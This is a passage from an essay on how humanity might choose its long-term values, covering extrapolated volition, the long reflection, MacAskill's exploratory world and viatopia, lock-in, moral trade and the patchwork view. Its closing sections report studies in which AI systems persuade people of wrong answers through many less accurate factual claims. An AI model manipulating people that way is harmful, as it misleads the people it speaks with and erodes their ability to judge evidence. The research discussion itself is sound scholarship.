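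A libertarian objected to Yudkowsky that a collective procedure could coerce individuals, and wanted each person's volition to govern only that person, something like Nozick's framework. Yudkowsky replied that choosing this for everyone would impose libertarianism on humanity. He added that people could move from a collective procedure to an individual one if they wanted to, but could not move back, because they would no longer have a way to decide together. The first point is fair, since the libertarian's rule isn't neutral either. The second supports starting with a collective procedure only if that procedure would let people leave it.

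Yudkowsky has a stricter rule for dealings between people. If a friend has heard your argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision stands, because humans predict one another badly and are too eager to run other people's lives for their own good. He thinks different precautions apply to an AI. But humans would decide to build the AI and switch it on, and would do so on behalf of billions of people who had never heard the argument.

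Imposing a procedure might still be justified in an emergency, if the alternative were extinction or a tyrant's values fixed forever. Stopping a slave ship was justified partly because it gave the captives back some control over their lives, and a procedure can similarly be judged by how much control it leaves people. Ord's reflection does fairly well. Somebody would force people to wait, but they could argue in person, change their minds and campaign to end the pause. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, once the AI was running, people could affect it only through its predictions of what they would want. He expected this to be temporary, because as people grew wiser their actual votes would come to match their volitions and could take over, but until then the AI would judge whether they were wise enough.

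## The morally exploratory world and viatopia: many experiments, no fixed end

Ord's long reflection would put all of humanity into one debate, where an early mistake could spread to everyone. In the fourth chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill describes an arrangement closer to Mill's, which he calls a morally exploratory world. Many societies live by different norms at the same time. They share rules that make the morally better norms more likely to win in the long run, even if nobody knows in advance which norms those are.

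### Fair competition between societies

MacAskill's first concern is to keep options open. He fears value lock-in, which he defines as an event that makes one value system or set of systems "persist for an extremely long time" (quoted in Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*). Lock-in could be caused by a world government, an AI that enforces fixed rules, or the first settlers in space, who might write the laws for everyone who comes later.

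A video about the book by the YouTube channel A Happier World illustrates lock-in with ancient China. Before 221 BC, several schools of thought competed there. The Mohists taught that people should care about others as much as about themselves, while the Legalists wanted heavy punishments and a strong state. Then the state of Qin, which followed the Legalists, conquered its rivals and suppressed the other schools. Qin fell 15 years later, and Confucianism, not Legalism, dominated for most of the next two thousand years, with the sponsorship of later emperors. Because the conquest ended the competition, nobody knows how the Mohists would have done in a fair contest.

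To keep such a contest going, MacAskill wants free speech so that better ideas can spread, and "fairly free migration" so that people can leave bad societies for better ones, much as in Nozick's framework. The word "fairly" matters because a group can use free movement to take over a community. In the early 1980s, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh moved into Antelope, an Oregon town of a few dozen people, outvoted the residents and renamed the town Rajneesh.

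MacAskill also wants moral merit to decide what spreads, rather than conquest or birth rates. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) sees no reason why people with the correct moral views would be more likely to win a contest of force. Rules against conquest are familiar, even if states break them. A decent rule against winning by having more children is much harder to devise, because it would have to limit families or give some people's children less of a say. The least intrusive option may be to let each community govern itself whatever its size. A group that doubled every 20 years would then gain no power over its neighbours, although the arrangement would stop working once the group needed their land.

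To produce more variety, he proposes charter cities, which are new cities with their own laws where people could test different policies. A Happier World suggests cities for Marxists, environmentalists and anarchists, and cites Shenzhen, which China made a special economic zone in 1979. Average income there grew about two hundredfold in 40 years, and the rest of the country copied many of its policies. But Shenzhen is an easy case, because nearly everyone wants a higher income and can see it within a few years, and because a single government both set up the experiment and decided to copy it. Outsiders might argue for decades about whether an anarchist city had succeeded.

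Quillette's *The Problem with Longtermism* (2022) calls the proposal "extremely quixotic and almost certainly counterproductive". One serious difficulty is deciding who may end an experiment. Honduras passed a law in 2013 that allowed largely self-governing zones, and investors began building one, Próspera, on the island of Roatán. In 2022 a new Congress repealed the law. The company behind Próspera demanded nearly $11 billion, arguing that Honduras had guaranteed it 50 years of legal stability. Investors have reason to want such a guarantee, since few people will build a city that the next government can abolish. But Hondurans who never agreed to the zone would have to put up with it for those 50 years.

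### Searching without a map

Variety can help even people who don't value it for its own sake, as Gerald Gaus explains in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He pictures all possible societies as a landscape in which similar societies are close together and more just ones are higher up. The landscape has many peaks because institutions affect one another. For example, letting daughters inherit may do harm where parents arrange marriages, because parents may marry girls to their cousins to keep land in the family. Reformers therefore can't count on reaching the highest peak by making one improvement after another, since a society that only moves uphill will stop at the first peak it reaches.

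To see how this happens, suppose a society has three rules, each of which it can keep (0) or change (1). Then 000 means it has changed none of them, and 101 means it has changed the first and third.

| Rules changed | Societies | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 000 | 5 |
| One | 100, 010, 001 | 4 |
| Two | 110, 101, 011 | 6 |
| Three | 111 | 9 |

A society at 000 that tries one change at a time stays where it is, because any single change lowers its worth from 5 to 4. However long it kept experimenting this way, it would conclude that its old rules are best. A society founded at 101 reaches a worth of 9 by changing only the second rule.

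This is a problem for Popper's advice to change one institution and leave its surroundings alone. His method shows clearly what each change does, but a society that follows it strictly will never find out that three changes, each harmful alone, would be excellent together. Learning from neighbouring societies helps only if people copy enough of their rules. People at 000 who admire 101 have to borrow both of its new rules. If they borrow only one, they drop to 4 and may blame the neighbours.

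Founding more societies helps only if they start from different places. A hundred societies that all start at 000 will all stay there. Suppose instead that each society starts at one of the eight combinations, picked at random, and then keeps the first single change that improves matters. A society that starts with two or three rules changed always reaches 9. One that starts with a single rule changed has a one in three chance of going back to 000 and getting stuck there. Overall, a randomly founded society has a three in four chance of reaching 9. With three such societies, the chance that at least one reaches 9 is 63 in 64.

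Twenty rules can be combined in over a million ways, but the world has only about 200 countries, so even a very varied world would try only a few of the combinations. Finding out that a combination is bad also harms the people who live under it, many of whom will be children.

The example depends on everyone agreeing what a society is worth. Suppose the people at 000 care most about ties between the generations and think 111 is worth only 2. The success of 111 gives them no reason to copy it, and they may even see it as a warning. Gaus thinks this creates a dilemma. People with very different outlooks are the most likely to explore places that others would miss, but they are also the least likely to agree about what they find there. *Social experimentation in an unjust world* (Barrett and Buchanan, 2023) defends experiments because they can resolve uncertainty, including uncertainty about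 how to achieve things of social value. Experiments do this best when people already agree about what is valuable, as the players in the laboratory did about tokens.

Gaus himself would give up on a shared ideal and look for rules that people with different ideals can all live under. Those rules would let each group search in its own direction and learn what it can from the others, without settling which ideal is best.

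### The lock-in paradox

A later majority could repeal free speech or close the borders. To prevent a whole set of values from becoming permanent, a world may therefore have to make some rules and institutions permanent, which MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox. A Happier World's presenters say they are happy to accept this.

Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, objects that MacAskill and his movement presume to act as humanity's legislators without authority from present or future people. He says accepting moral disagreement means tolerating people who are closed-minded and dislike moral risk, whereas MacAskill wants the future to be open-minded and "morally exploratory".

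A defender could reply that a strict religious community may stay as closed-minded as it likes in an exploratory world, as long as it lets its members leave and does not interfere with its neighbours. This answers only part of the objection, because a community that believes apostates go to hell does not see the right to leave as a neutral rule. It will object even more if the rule requires its schools to teach children about other ways of life.

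Permanent rules can also be terrible. The framers of the United States Constitution exempted very few things from amendment, and one was the import of slaves, which no amendment could ban before 1808. In 1861 Congress approved an amendment meant to protect slavery permanently from federal interference, but too few states ratified it. Both differ from a permanent right to speak or leave because slaves could not use them to show that the provisions were wrong. Free speech lets people argue against anything, including free speech. But even if they won that argument, a permanent rule would stop them from acting on it.

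The alternative is to make commitments temporary and renew them. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) imagines the country that leads in AI inviting every other country to a one-month constitutional convention. If a month is too short, the delegates could adopt a constitution for a year and then renegotiate it. He hopes that a little reflection would persuade people that they need more.

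But he also warns that temporary power can become permanent in the same way. Suppose the leaders of a world government can secure their position for ten years, use those years to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. If each term has a 95 per cent chance of holding, they have about a 70 per cent chance of ruling for 1,270 years, which takes only seven terms. If every term lasted ten years, they would need 127 terms, and their chance would be less than 1 in 600. MacAskill calls this process lock-in escape velocity and says that even a minimal set of shared norms could lead to deeper lock-in this way. One commenter pointed out that constitutions that last longer each time are an example of what he fears. A limit on the length of any renewal would help, but that limit would have to be one of the permanent rules.

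MacAskill thinks the matter is urgent. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he estimates that the variance in how good the future might be, a measure of how much remains undecided, will shrink by about a third this century. He expects most of that reduction to come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover.

### Competition that nobody chose

A fair contest between societies needs somebody to enforce its rules. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023), Guive Assadi asks what happens without an enforcer. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

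His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so there were more of them and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming. Most people would probably have voted against this if there had been any way to hold a vote.

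Assadi thinks any of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants.
- States or other powers could coordinate closely enough to enforce such a ban together.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could safely ignore its competitors.

He argues that it is difficult to see how humanity could choose its future without at least one of these. If he is right, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three are missing. Someone who gives each condition an even chance, assuming the earlier ones have failed, should put the chance that all three are missing at one in eight. To get it below 1 per cent, they would have to give each condition about a 78 per cent chance instead.

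The first two conditions are awkward for MacAskill. He fears that a world government could lock in its values, and a coalition that could stop every state from breaking its rules would have much the same power. The third fits his exploratory world better, since each society could try out its norms without worrying about invasion. But it would protect bad societies too. If Lagos and Brazil could have kept out the British navy, Britain could not have annexed Lagos or stopped Brazil's slave trade.

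Schliesser's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) criticises MacAskill for neglecting this subject. Schliesser writes that anyone who values cultural variety should study the practices and institutions that prevent empire, whereas MacAskill treats technology as what determines whether values become locked in. The criticism is fair when applied to MacAskill's exploratory world, which would need the variety of Mill's Europe without the frequent wars that came with it.

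Assadi does not claim that an evolutionary future would be bad, and he counts some competition as part of a chosen future rather than an evolutionary one. His example is businesses competing for customers under laws that people made for that purpose. The exploratory world, if it worked, would be competition of this kind. Hanson worries that selection among cultures has become too weak to correct bad norms, while Assadi suspects that this weakness may not last long. If growth eventually stops and population catches up with resources, people will again have few spare resources to maintain norms that put them at a disadvantage.

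### A waystation

MacAskill later turned from the exploratory world to the broader idea of viatopia, a society on track for a near-best future. Forethought compares such a society to high ground that lost travellers climb to survey the terrain. In Gaus's landscape, societies get stuck on the nearest high ground, so the travellers must be willing to come down again.

He contrasts viatopia with both utopias and Popper's piecemeal engineering, which tackles the most urgent problem first. He argues that this approach works badly when many huge problems arrive together and their solutions conflict. For example, people might want to speed up AI to cure diseases but also slow it down to gain time to think. Popper might reply that a government can rank problems without a picture of the future. The ranking would still require some view of which losses people could not reverse, and viatopia is largely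 an attempt to provide that view.

He starts from John Rawls's idea of primary goods, things that rational people want whatever else they want, and looks for the equivalent for a whole society. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society to steer. It should keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and make decisions in ways that help them get what they value. These arrangements should be hard to overturn, which raises the lock-in paradox again. The society should also organise its deliberations "so that better arguments and ideas win out over time".

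This last condition describes the result that an open-ended process is supposed to produce, but not how to produce it. MacAskill himself said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that what is morally right, and what the best arguments support, is one of many forces acting on what people believe, and unfortunately a weak one.

In the opening section's model, a weak force means a small r. If r is 0.002 and nothing else favours either side, the better norm takes about 1,100 periods to go from half the population to nine tenths. If a steady pull the other way, s, is greater than 0.002, the better norm loses. Such a pull could come from prestige or birth rates, for instance. Most of MacAskill's conditions would therefore help by keeping s small and allowing plenty of time for r to have an effect. Peace and abundance remove some of the pressures that can outweigh arguments, though they don't improve the arguments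 themselves.

### Why people may not agree

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people with power are unlikely to come to agree on what is good and act on it, even under reasonably good conditions.

People already agree that health and wealth are good, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both vote for a hospital. Once technology has given everybody good health, the first may want to put people in near-permanent bliss with hardly any desires left, which the second would regard as a disaster. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so views that are close now may move far apart as they reflect more.

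Some present agreement also comes from pressure. Mill wanted the Mormons left alone, for example, but the US government pressed their church hard to give up polygamy, and in 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation that it should. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, and the descendants of those who were coerced do so sincerely. A survey of their opinions would not reveal how that norm took hold.

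Past moral progress gives only limited reassurance. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that groups often won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens, about 200 million of which are slaughtered each day, cannot do this. Neither can people who do not exist yet, or digital minds designed never to complain.

They then argue that convergence is doubtful whether or not there are independent moral truths. If there are, the truth may be so strange that people would not want to act on it, and some might avoid learning it, as people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. If there are none, people who start with different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach exactly the same view. Two people could both conclude that only pleasure matters and still disagree about which experiences are most pleasant and which kinds of brain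 should have them.

The argument depends heavily on how much agreement a good future needs. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that the best futures are a narrow target, so even small remaining disagreements would lose most of the possible value. Someone with lower ambitions can accept nearly everything they say and worry less. Agreement that nobody should own slaves or go hungry would leave a lot unsettled but still make the world far better than it is now.

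### Trading between moral views

People who will not agree may still be able to bargain, which Toby Ord called moral trade in a 2015 article. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about littering. Bob starts recycling in return for Annie's promise to stop littering. Both think the world has improved, although neither has changed the other's mind.

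The gains could be very large if people care about different things. Suppose one group wants a pleasant, familiar society close to home, and could get 95 per cent of what it wants from our galaxy alone. Another group wants as many happy beings as possible and doesn't mind where they live. If they split every galaxy in half, each gets about half of what it wants. If the first group takes our galaxy and the second takes all the others, the first gets 95 per cent of what it wants and the second gets nearly everything.

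Trade works badly between people who want to use the same thing in incompatible ways. Two groups who want the whole universe to worship different gods have little to offer each other, although an outsider might think their values were almost identical. Threats are a worse problem. Someone who does not care about animals could threaten to torture large numbers of them unless an animal lover pays, and whether or not she pays, she is worse off than if he had never existed. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that, on many moral views, spending even a small share of resources on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value. They also warn that if only a few people hold power, there may be nobody to bargain for the correct moral view, and that a majority could ban things that a minority values highly.

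Moral trade does not select better norms, because what each view gets depends on what its supporters own and would accept. British emancipation was partly such a trade, between taxpayers who hated slavery and owners who accepted their money. The enslaved people were what the two sides bargained over, and had nothing to offer except their own labour, which legally belonged to their owners. A minority that cares about chickens or digital minds could buy them better treatment. That would be a real improvement, but its size would depend on the minority's wealth, not on how badly the chickens or digital minds suffer.

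### A patchwork instead

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to hope for moral convergence. Several of them work at Google DeepMind, though they speak for themselves. They criticise what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the belief that rational people who talked for long enough under ideal conditions would settle on a single ethics. They think this belief, usually unstated, has led AI developers to look for one set of values for every system. They expect systems built this way to provoke resistance and weaken trust in institutions.

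One proposal is to treat disagreement as normal and manage the conflicts it causes. Communities would adapt AI systems to their own norms and keep revising them, and authority would be divided among many overlapping bodies. Society would resemble a quilt to which people keep adding patches without following a finished pattern.

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), makes a related objection to Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. It doubts that all moral disagreement comes from misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that people's best selves would reject. It adds that people react as strongly to violations of norms peculiar to their own culture as to violations of norms that philosophers consider universal, and that they don't easily notice the difference. This is a reason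 to distrust anyone's list of rules that should be permanent, since its writers can mistake a local custom for a self-evident truth.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that people will converge, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether that matters. If there is a best future and it is hard to find, a patchwork in which each community does what it finds appropriate may achieve almost none of its value. But if no community's answer is better than another's, nothing is lost when they don't converge. Most people probably hold a view in between, and think a community can be wrong about slavery but not about table manners.

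The patchwork also works better for disagreements between communities than for disagreements within them. In the Sudanese villages divided over genital cutting, an AI system that followed "the community's norms" would have to take one side of a family argument. Managing conflict would mean giving dissenters some protection, and the rules for that protection would have to come from somewhere other than the patch's majority.

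### Arguments that win

All these proposals leave a lot to persuasion, and AI systems are becoming very good at it. In 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues reported an experiment in which people took an online quiz while a persuader tried to talk them into a particular answer. An AI system succeeded more often than human persuaders who earned a bonus for success, whether the answer was right or wrong.

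The system may have persuaded people of right answers by giving better reasons, but that cannot explain how it also persuaded them of wrong ones. A 2025 study in *Science* by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, involving nearly 77,000 people in Britain, found that AI systems persuaded people largely by making many factual claims. The methods that made the systems more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. A listener who tries to follow the evidence can be misled because she responds to what look like reasons.

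Hearing both sides may help people judge a question. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who had not read a story answered 88 per cent of questions about it correctly after two AI systems had argued for opposite answers, compared with 60 per cent without the debate. The judges became more accurate when each debater used the most persuasive of several drafts. However, each question had a right answer in a text, and the debaters could quote passages that the judges knew were genuine. No passage can settle a question such as whether a life needs an end, so debate may not help as much there.

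AI persuaders could also let researchers run a test that is impossible with historical cases, by randomly assigning the same system to argue for norm A or norm B. Suppose it moves listeners 12 points when arguing for A and 10 when arguing for B. Then at most 2 of the 12 points reflect the merits of A, and even those may come from what the listeners already believed. The other 10 come from the persuader's skill, which either side could use.

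If B's supporters can pay for twice as many conversations, they will win even though their case is weaker. Equal time for both sides would let the small difference in merit count, which is a reason to ration such persuaders rather than ban them. But somebody would then have to decide which views get equal time.
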